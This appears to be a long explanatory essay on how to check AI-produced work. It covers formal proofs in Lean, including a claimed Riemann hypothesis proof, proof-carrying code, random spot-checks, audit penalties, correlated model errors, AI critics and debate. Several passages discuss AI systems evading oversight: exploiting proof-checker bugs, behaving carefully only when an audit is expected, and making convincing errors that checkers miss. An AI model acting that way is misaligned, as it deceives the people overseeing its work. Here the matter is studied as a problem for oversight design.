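Analyzing the original data cannot show whether new mice would respond in the same way. The cancer project's timetable gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. If AI did all the design, analysis, writing and peer review instantly, the average replication would still take 102 weeks (12 to prepare and 90 to run the experiments), about half as long as before.

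AI could probably shorten those 102 weeks too, for example by working out sooner why a team can't detect the glow from its tumour cells. Robots could do more of the handling. But researchers would still have to wait six weeks for a tumour to grow, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof as fast as it can run. Laboratories can run more experiments at once, as they did with LK-99, though each one needs its own materials and equipment.

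Missing data can also stop an AI agent before it starts. Only 4 of the 193 cancer experiments had any public data, and for 131 the organisers got none even after asking. The original scientists could have saved them much of this trouble by publishing their data and full methods and putting their materials in a public repository. The team that had to remake the plasmid put its own copy in one, so the next laboratory can order the plasmid without waiting for a legal agreement with the original scientists.

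## Making the producer supply evidence that is cheap to check

Publishing data and methods is one example of a general way to reduce the work of checking. The customer accepts only answers that come with a certificate and rejects even good answers that lack one. The producer does extra work once so that everyone who checks the answer does less.

Whether this lowers the total cost depends on how many people check. A certificate saves work overall when

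extra production cost < number of checkers × (checking cost without it − checking cost with it)

Suppose a script takes three hours to check by reading. With a machine-checkable proof, a checker would need only half an hour to confirm what the proof shows. If the proof takes 30 hours to write, it saves time overall only when there are more than twelve checkers. With one checker, writing and checking the proof takes 30.5 hours, compared with three hours for reading the script. With a hundred checkers, the total falls from 300 hours to 80.

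Certificates become worthwhile sooner when most answers are wrong. If only one script in twenty works, the same as the share of curl's vulnerability reports that were real in 2025, a checker reads for 60 hours to find a good one. Requiring proofs cuts that to 30.5 hours of work, even with a single checker. This assumes that a computer rejects bad proofs at once and that people with bad scripts soon give up trying to prove that they work.

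AI lowers the break-even point by making certificates faster to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If AI cut the 30 hours in the script example to one, the proof would be worth producing even for a single checker.

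### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians usually skip steps that other experts can fill in, but a formal proof has to include them all. For example, the steps in a formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even are to write the numbers as 2m and 2n, apply the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and then apply the definition of "even".

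In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. It doesn't matter whether the steps came from a professor, an AI system or a lucky guess. The software that helps people write proofs can be large and full of bugs, because the kernel checks whatever that software produces.

Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one new kernel checks the whole library in about 100 seconds, using eight processor threads running in parallel. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 12,500 hours to read it.

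The kernel can have bugs. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding them, including some that could let a false proof through. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written kernels, since they are unlikely to share a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote along with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is somewhat circular. But the proof would be wrong only if the official kernel had a bug that happened to let through a faulty proof about con-leche, which seems unlikely.

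Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked to, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals 0) all lie on one line. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude.

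According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge released the claimed proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He chose not to publish a prose draft, which had run past 250,000 pages, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Reading the code at 200 lines an hour would take 85,000 hours, or more than 40 working years.

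Computers checked the proof the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the kernel con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. This run used a newer version of con-leche because the one that came with Lean couldn't handle one definition. Another kernel, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

Anyone starting from the source files first had to compile them, which took 21 hours on a large cloud machine, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof covers about six weeks, so compiling and checking took roughly 2% as long. This compares only elapsed time, and the search may have used far more computing power than the check.

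On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, not a weaker claim under the same name. The proof-checking kernels worked on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not affect.

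Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. This check rules out a "proof" that adds the hypothesis itself as an axiom.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude. They had to rewrite the proof to make it this short. Volunteers who tried deleting unused code from the original could remove only about 8%, and what was left never compiled. The short version compiles in one to two hours on a 12-core computer, and it passed Rubinstein's checks with six kernels. A few days of extra work by the producer made every later check much less work. A person could read the whole proof in about 380 hours at the same speed.

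### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Somebody has to confirm that both exclusions belong there. The zeta function has zeros at the negative even numbers, but Riemann's claim leaves them out. Excluding 1 is only a precaution, because the function has no finite value there and the value Mathlib assigns isn't 0.

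This was an easy case, because experts had already vetted the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported the formal statement sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. A map of the code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the whole claim is in two files, so someone who wants to know only what Alpöge proved can ignore the other 175,185 files.

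Small slips can change what a statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement, but a slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

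Sometimes the formal proof is about a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said the code did, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume so.

Other statements take a lot of work to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions in one AI-written version. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were correct was that the proof succeeded. This is good evidence against accidental mistakes, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence that nobody deliberately chose definitions to make the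 theorem easy to prove.

Understanding the proof is a separate task from checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician Persiflage (2026) welcomes the result but insists that understanding is the goal. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight. Their argument is about what counts as a proof, and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Anyone who wants to use the thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis needs only to know that it is true. But a mathematician who hopes to reuse the proof's ideas needs an explanation, and a kernel can't check whether an explanation is good.

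### Programs that arrive with a proof

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software and called it proof-carrying code. An operating system sometimes has to run an untrusted program at full speed without letting it read or damage other programs' memory. The operating system's makers publish a safety policy, such as "read only the memory you were given", and the programmer attaches a proof that the program complies.

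The receiving computer derives from the program a formula that, if true, guarantees that every instruction obeys the policy. A small checker then confirms that the attached proof establishes this formula. For example, suppose a program adds up a list of n numbers, stored at positions 0 to n − 1. For each read, the formula requires the position to be at least 0 and less than n. The producer supplies the invariant that the position is never negative, and the loop's stopping rule keeps it below n. Finding the right invariants was much of the work on seL4, but checking a supplied invariant is mechanical.

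Tampering with the program on its way to the customer doesn't help an attacker. Changing the program usually changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the changed program also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out particular network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the computer had to do it only once. The filters then ran faster than versions made safe by other methods, such as checks during each run. The benefit of a certificate therefore grows with the number of times a program runs, much as it grows with the number of separate checkers.

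*Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) describes a related method for graphics processors, which run the same code in thousands of threads at once. When a programmer compiles the code, Lean proofs show that no thread reads past the end of its data and that threads don't interfere with each other's memory, so the finished program can skip those checks while it runs. The proofs don't establish that the results are correct, so a program that subtracts two lists when it should add them would still pass.

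### Questions the producer can't predict

A certificate can be an exchange of messages instead of a fixed text. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power asks a powerful prover random questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) gives the two properties such a system needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that any prover, honest or not, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

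A verifier can check some claims that have no known short proof by questioning the prover. One example is the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

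Random questions can also make another computer's work quick to check. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two square matrices (tables of numbers) without multiplying them. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the producer returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50.

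The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones. Multiplying a matrix by r means multiplying each row by r entry by entry and adding up the results. The checker multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares this with C times r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
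| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

For any wrong matrix of any size, at least half of the possible lists expose the error. If C is wrong in some column, switching that column's entry in the list between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero both times. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss an error less than once in a million checks.

Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the school method takes 10¹² multiplications. Twenty rounds of checking take at most 6 × 10⁹, which is 0.6% of that number. The check also works unusually well against a dishonest producer, because each round has at least a one-half chance of detecting an error, wherever it is. But the producer must hand over C before the checker tosses the coins that determine r, because a producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second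 column.

Computer scientists have extended this to much more general computations. The GKR protocol, described in Wang's survey, splits a computation into layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier asks random questions that reduce a claim about the output to a claim about the layer below, and so on until only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check directly. The method works because two different polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines meet at most once. If the prover sends a wrong polynomial, comparing it with the right one at a random point will almost certainly reveal the difference.

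Producing the evidence usually takes far more work than the computation itself. Suppose a program runs in one second, evidence that it ran correctly takes 1,000 seconds to produce, and checking the evidence takes a hundredth of a second. A single customer would do better to run the program again. If 100,000 computers all need to be sure of the result, as can happen on a blockchain, the evidence reduces the total computing time from 100,000 seconds to about 2,000.

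### Sending back what nobody can check

Christiano's advice to send back work that is hard to check worked well in mathematics in 2026. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. The author refused to make any claim about the proof until it compiled, so Anthropic, which could easily provide the hardware, lent the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

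No certificate exists for some other kinds of good work. No attachment can show that a research report includes every important study, or that new mice will respond the same way as those in a cancer paper. A partial certificate may still help. If a report quotes the relevant passage next to each claim, readers can check whether the passage supports the claim without searching the source, although they still don't know whether the source is right. Checkers also need to test the evidence themselves, because a producer can fake it, as happened with the debugger output sent to curl.

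Refusing every answer that lacks a certificate can waste a lot of good work. Suppose a customer receives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and worth $100 each, and can't tell which ones are wrong. Half of the right answers could come with a certificate. Accepting only those gives the customer $4,500, ignoring the cost of the certificates. Accepting all 100 gives $9,000 minus the harm from the ten wrong answers. Requiring certificates is therefore better only if each wrong answer does more than $450 of harm. If only a tenth of the right answers could have certificates, that threshold would rise to $810.

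The policy also changes what producers choose to make. If customers pay only for certified work, a software company may put its effort into proving that a program never crashes and neglect whether it is useful, which is much harder to specify. Requiring certificates therefore makes sense mainly where a mistake would do far more harm than a good answer is worth, as with flight-control software but not a list of restaurant suggestions.

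## Checking a sample and penalising errors

When work can't come with a certificate of correctness, a customer can check a random sample to estimate how much of the whole is wrong. Checking can also make careless work unprofitable, if the producer loses enough whenever a check finds an error.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the items in a large batch is wrong. A randomly chosen item is right with probability 1 − p, so for n random checks

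chance of missing every error = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the entries in a database are wrong, 50 checks will find no errors 36% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes 149 checks. This number hardly depends on the size of the database, so sampling saves the most time on large jobs. At three minutes per entry, 149 checks take about seven and a half hours, while checking all of 10,000 entries would take 500 hours.

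If about 3 ÷ p checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below p. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses this to work out when people can stop checking an AI model's drafts. In the example, a checker spends five minutes on average looking for a defect in each draft and ten minutes repairing any defect found, while a missed defect wastes 600 minutes later. Each defect caught saves 590 minutes, so checking saves time overall only if more than 5 in 590 drafts, or 0.85%, are defective. To be 95% confident that a model's defect rate is below that, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no defects.

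The formula assumes that a checker recognises every error in the sample, but the PhD students who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues accepted more than a quarter of the planted errors. If a checker recognises only 70% of errors, the database needs 213 checks instead of 149.

Some parts of the work may deserve more checks than others. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) fact-checked what Claude told its user while building a 21,000-line program. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. At those rates, a checker would find an error in about one in five design fixes and one in eighteen factual statements. The figures come from one project, but anyone with similar records could use them to decide what to check more often.

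### One fatal flaw

Sampling suits a database because a few wrong entries usually do little harm. Suppose instead that a program of 100,000 lines has a security hole in one line. An auditor who reads 5,000 random lines, which takes 25 hours at 200 lines an hour, misses the hole 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 95,000 lines. This calculation applies only if the hole is visible in a single line, but it may depend on how several distant parts of the program interact.

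A clean sample is good evidence that few lines are faulty, but the customer needs to know that none are. Checking where flaws are likely makes more sense, and AI critics are meant to do this.

### Making careless work unprofitable

Penalties can improve even the work that nobody checks. Let q be the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects poor work, F the producer's total loss if caught, and g the gain from working carelessly. A careless producer gains g and loses F with probability q × d, so honest work pays when

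q × d × F ≥ g

Suppose a firm sells research reports for $1,000 each and saves $200 on each by skipping the fact-checking. The customer audits one report in ten, and an audit detects the skipped work 80% of the time. To deter skipping, the penalty F must be at least $200 ÷ 0.08 = $2,500. Refusing to pay for a bad report costs the firm only $1,000, so skipping the work is still profitable. If the customer audits one report in four, a $1,000 penalty is just enough to remove the gain. At $600 per audit, these audits cost an average of $150 per report.

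Better audits work as well as more frequent ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data safeguards and notices 80% of the faults among those 8. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The book recommends automated checks, which can raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost.

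False accusations weaken the deterrent because honest producers also risk the penalty. If audits in the research example wrongly condemned 20% of honest reports, honesty would reduce an audited producer's chance of being penalised only from 80% to 20%, and F would have to rise to about $3,300.

### When to audit, and whether to announce it

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when an investor should pay to check a firm's reported earnings. Only the firm knows its earnings unless there is an audit, which is expensive but always accurate. The two sides agree beforehand on the payments and on which reports lead to an audit. If unaudited reports required different payments, the firm would always choose the report with the lowest one, so they must all require the same payment. The best contract with fixed audit rules therefore resembles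 ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount, and the investor audits only when the firm says it can't pay.

Townsend showed that random audits can do better still. Suppose a firm earns either $50,000 or $150,000, and owes the investor $40,000 after a bad year and $100,000 after a good one. Hiding a good year saves the firm $60,000 if the investor doesn't audit, but if the investor does, the firm loses the $50,000 it would have kept by being honest. A firm that cares only about its average earnings will tell the truth as long as the investor audits at least 55% of reported bad years. Heavier punishments allow fewer audits.

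Townsend's model implies auditing the reports that a liar would want to send. For most delivered work, that means every report of a finished job, so the customer still has to sample. The model also assumes that earnings depend on luck, not effort, so it applies less to carelessness than to lying.

Townsend's investor is bound by the agreed rules. In many inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, the inspector is free to decide whether inspecting is worth the cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies the idea to ticket inspections in Munich. If every passenger paid, inspections would be a waste of money, but if inspections stopped, nobody would pay. In equilibrium

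share of passengers inspected = fare ÷ fine

share of passengers who dodge = cost of one inspection ÷ fine

If the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each inspection costs €1.50, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. Fines should then exactly cover the cost of inspecting, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suspects that regular dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, which would break the assumption that inspections are random.

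Some cheating remains in this model because without it the inspector would have no reason to inspect. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes how the inspector can avoid this by announcing a strategy and committing to it. A customer who wants honest work should therefore fix the audit rate in advance and keep to it, even after a long run of clean audits.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also lets the auditor commit first, but assumes that the people being audited settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. This assumption is a sensible precaution when the audit budget is fixed and many people could cheat at once, since each of them would be less likely to face an audit.

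### Reputation, deposits, fees and liability

A customer can rarely fine a supplier, but can stop buying. In the research example, the firm had to lose $2,500, and the unpaid fee covered $1,000 of that. If the firm makes $100 profit on each report, losing 15 future orders covers the other $1,500. This works only if the producer can't return under another name, as people banned from reporting flaws to curl did.

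A deposit gives the sender something to lose. Suppose a software project pays $500 for a real vulnerability and keeps a $50 deposit if the report is false. A report is then worth sending only if the sender thinks it has at least a 9% chance of being real (50 ÷ 550). Without the deposit, a report with a 1% chance is worth sending if it takes a minute to write. A $50 submission fee would deter about the same people, but people with real findings would have to pay it too. Curl rejected a fee partly for that reason and removed the reward instead. However, a project that keeps the deposits from rejected reports gains by rejecting good ones.

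Liability makes the producer pay for harm discovered later, so it can deter errors even if the customer never audits. But somebody has to trace the harm to the producer, and the producer has to be able to pay. Liability gives a company with $1 million in assets little more reason to prevent a billion-dollar disaster than a million-dollar one.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

A cap on volume doesn't require anyone to judge quality. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors share before peer review), limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

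The limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon. Since 2024, arXiv had already limited each person to three active submissions at a time.

Submissions rose despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The total might have been higher without the limit, but one month is too short to tell.

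There are good reasons to expect the limit to have a small effect. It applies only to the author who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting. It also doesn't restrict how many people submit, so about 21,000 people sending two papers each could match October's total without breaking the rule. The limit also treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone with three worthless ones.

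### Penalties for an AI system

An AI model has no money to lose, so a fine can't deter it directly. But a fine can lead a developer who is liable for the model's mistakes to train it differently. Training can also take the place of a fine, because it makes behaviour that earns low rewards less likely.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh what they gain against the risk and severity of punishment. They model training as an inspection game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium

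audit rate = temptation to answer badly ÷ (reward for a good answer − reward for a bad answer that is caught)

A harsher penalty increases the fraction's denominator and so reduces auditing. It doesn't change the share of bad answers, which settles at the level where auditing is just worth its cost. Reducing that share requires cheaper audits or larger rewards to the auditor for catching bad answers.

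The equilibrium is unstable, so the researchers used a program to adjust the rewards throughout training. They tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote code or declined, and the auditor could challenge the code with a test. Wrong answers fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses, including those where the solver declined. The best of the other training methods ended at 59.8%. On a separate set of problems, the model also gave fewer wrong answers, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than a model trained with fixed rewards.

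Each method had only one training run. Ready-made tests scored every answer, so checking took little work. When an answer takes more work to check than to produce, training can penalise only the errors that somebody detects. If checkers notice clumsy errors but miss convincing ones, the trained model may make mostly convincing errors.

Audits can continue once a model is in use. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a scheduler that spends a fixed budget on the checks that improve detection most for their cost. The scheduler picks the claims to check at random, because an agent that can predict its audits could be careful only when it expects one. Audit results also affect how much authority and budget the agent gets next. Taking authority away limits the damage an unreliable agent can do, even if the threat of losing it doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

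### When copies share an error

Copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The spot-check formula still holds if the checker draws at random from all the finished work, because the randomness comes from the draw. It can fail badly if the sample comes from only a few parts of the work. Suppose agents write reports in batches of 100, and 2% of the batches rest on a mistaken assumption that ruins every report in them. Checking ten reports from each of 15 batches misses the problem 74% of the time, because it tests only 15 batches for the mistake. Checking one report from each of 150 batches involves the same number of reports but misses the problem only 5% of the time.

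A clean sample is also weak evidence about situations it doesn't include. A model that has processed 149 invoices in euros correctly may still misread invoices in yen, and if it does, every copy of it will too. Among fifty human bookkeepers, some would probably get them right. But once someone finds the model's mistake, the developer may be able to correct it in all the copies at once.

Methods that combine AI and human checking can overlook errors shared across items. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a way to judge a batch by having an AI system score some items and people check a selection. The method assumes that the items are independent and that the AI's accuracy is known, so shared errors could make its conclusions look more certain than they are.

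Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

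Voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If the checker makes the same mistake as the producer, d is zero for that mistake, and checking a larger sample won't help.

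### Keeping checkers attentive

Checkers may also stop looking if they expect to find nothing. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. In Lijo's model of a human checker, overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes about 7 minutes per task, but underestimating it tenfold can waste about 34 once missed errors are counted.

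Keeping people careful by paying them for accurate results gets more expensive as AI improves. Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $1 of effort per item, and the AI is wrong on 1% of items. Care then improves at most one item in a hundred, so the bonus for each correct item has to be at least $100. At an error rate of 0.1%, it has to be at least $1,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that under such schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

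The customer can get around this by planting known errors, as Huang and colleagues did to test their experts. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a $20 bonus for each one caught covers the $1 of effort per item, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like real ones, and somebody has to remove them before anyone uses the work.

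## Using AI critics and debate to find flaws

Checking a random sample of a program's lines will probably miss a security hole that is in only one line. An AI critic can read every line and point out suspected flaws for a person to judge. This saves work if recognising a flaw takes much less effort than finding it, as Christiano expected for security holes.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a case where ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside a folder called /safedir. The code checked whether the file's location began with the folder's name. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, detected that files in a similarly named folder would also pass this check. A programmer who had missed the mistake can confirm it in a minute, since "/safedir-private" also begins with "/safedir".

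An auditor needs about 500 hours to read a 100,000-line program once. If a critic lists 100 suspected flaws and the auditor needs half an hour to judge each one, the review takes only 50 hours. This comparison is fair only if the critic finds about as many serious flaws as the auditor would by reading the program, and if the auditor can tell from the critic's explanations which flaws are real.

### Critics as assistants to people

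Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). For example, one summary was criticised for saying that a story took place in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the AI's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, in about the same time. They also found 50% more of the flaws in summaries that someone had written to mislead them. Most of the flaws they listed came straight from the AI, so they were largely judging flaws rather than searching for them.

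Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise than those of smaller models. But the models sometimes recognised a bad answer and could not explain what was wrong with it, which is little help to a person who needs the explanation to judge the answer.

CriticGPT did the same for code. To train and test it, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than they did. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

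CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and more trivial ones. Programmers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than programmers working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. The code samples were short, so the results provide little evidence about programs with many files.

OpenAI also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer confirmed a serious one 24% of the time. Second reviewers working without the critic found one in only 6% of such answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three-quarters of its reports on these answers didn't lead people to lower the rating much.

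Newer AI checkers can help people find more flaws in less time. In the FactReview test, graduate students found more real problems in scientific papers with an AI report than without one, and took about a quarter of the time.

### What false alarms cost

A critic that reports more suspected flaws tends to catch more real ones but also to invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT a setting that controls this tradeoff, but they didn't know which balance was best for training AI systems.

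For a person, the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends on how much work checking would take without the critic. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, two of them flawed, and reading each function carefully takes 15 minutes, or 250 hours in total. A critic finds both flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the other functions, which makes 52 reports. At half an hour each, judging them takes 26 hours. Only one report in 26 identifies a real flaw, but the critic has still saved about 90% of the work. The saving would disappear if dismissing each false alarm took five hours.

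It would also disappear if nobody had planned to read the functions. The 26 hours would then be extra work, which is closer to what curl's maintainers face when they receive an AI scan of their code.

Critics also disagree about what to flag. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had AI models check 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts, meaning methods that reach the right answer without the analysis the problem was designed to test. Gemini flagged 26.4% of the solutions, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, so GPT-5.2 flagged at least 60 solutions that Claude accepted. The researchers found that GPT-5.2 responded to stricter instructions by flagging more solutions, and they used a majority vote instead of a single model's judgment. The models also tended to miss shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them to solve.

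A different checker, which looked for mistakes in individual steps, was bad at detecting shortcuts. Only about 42% of the solutions it flagged used one. A shortcut can be free of mistakes, so a critic built to find one kind of flaw can be unreliable at finding another.

### Why two opponents might do better than one adviser

A person who can't tell whether a criticism is right could ask another AI system to criticise it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to do this. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning.

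"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The argument continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because a debater who knew of a better one would have named it.

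Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also give a theoretical argument in which an efficient computer program replaces the human judge. If one adviser supplies an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle problems in NP, where every true "yes" has a short proof. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle harder questions, such as whether there is a plan with no good objection. Each further round allows a reply to the last argument. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however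 long it takes.

For example, suppose a debater claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The rules require the debater to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Because the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater must divide it again. After about 20 divisions, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and test whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

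A single adviser can do the same in an interactive proof, by answering a verifier's random questions. But in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the theorems behind this require an exact definition of the problem. They don't apply when the answer depends on something nobody can write as a program, such as a person's judgement of whether a contract is fair. Adding a second debater avoids this problem, because the two can narrow their disagreement to one point and ask a person to judge it.

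### Making the honest side's work affordable

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half contains the mistake. That is easy for primes below one million, but counting the primes below a number with hundreds of digits would take more computation than anyone could carry out. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. When debaters have limited computing power, a liar could win by making a claim that takes too much work to refute.

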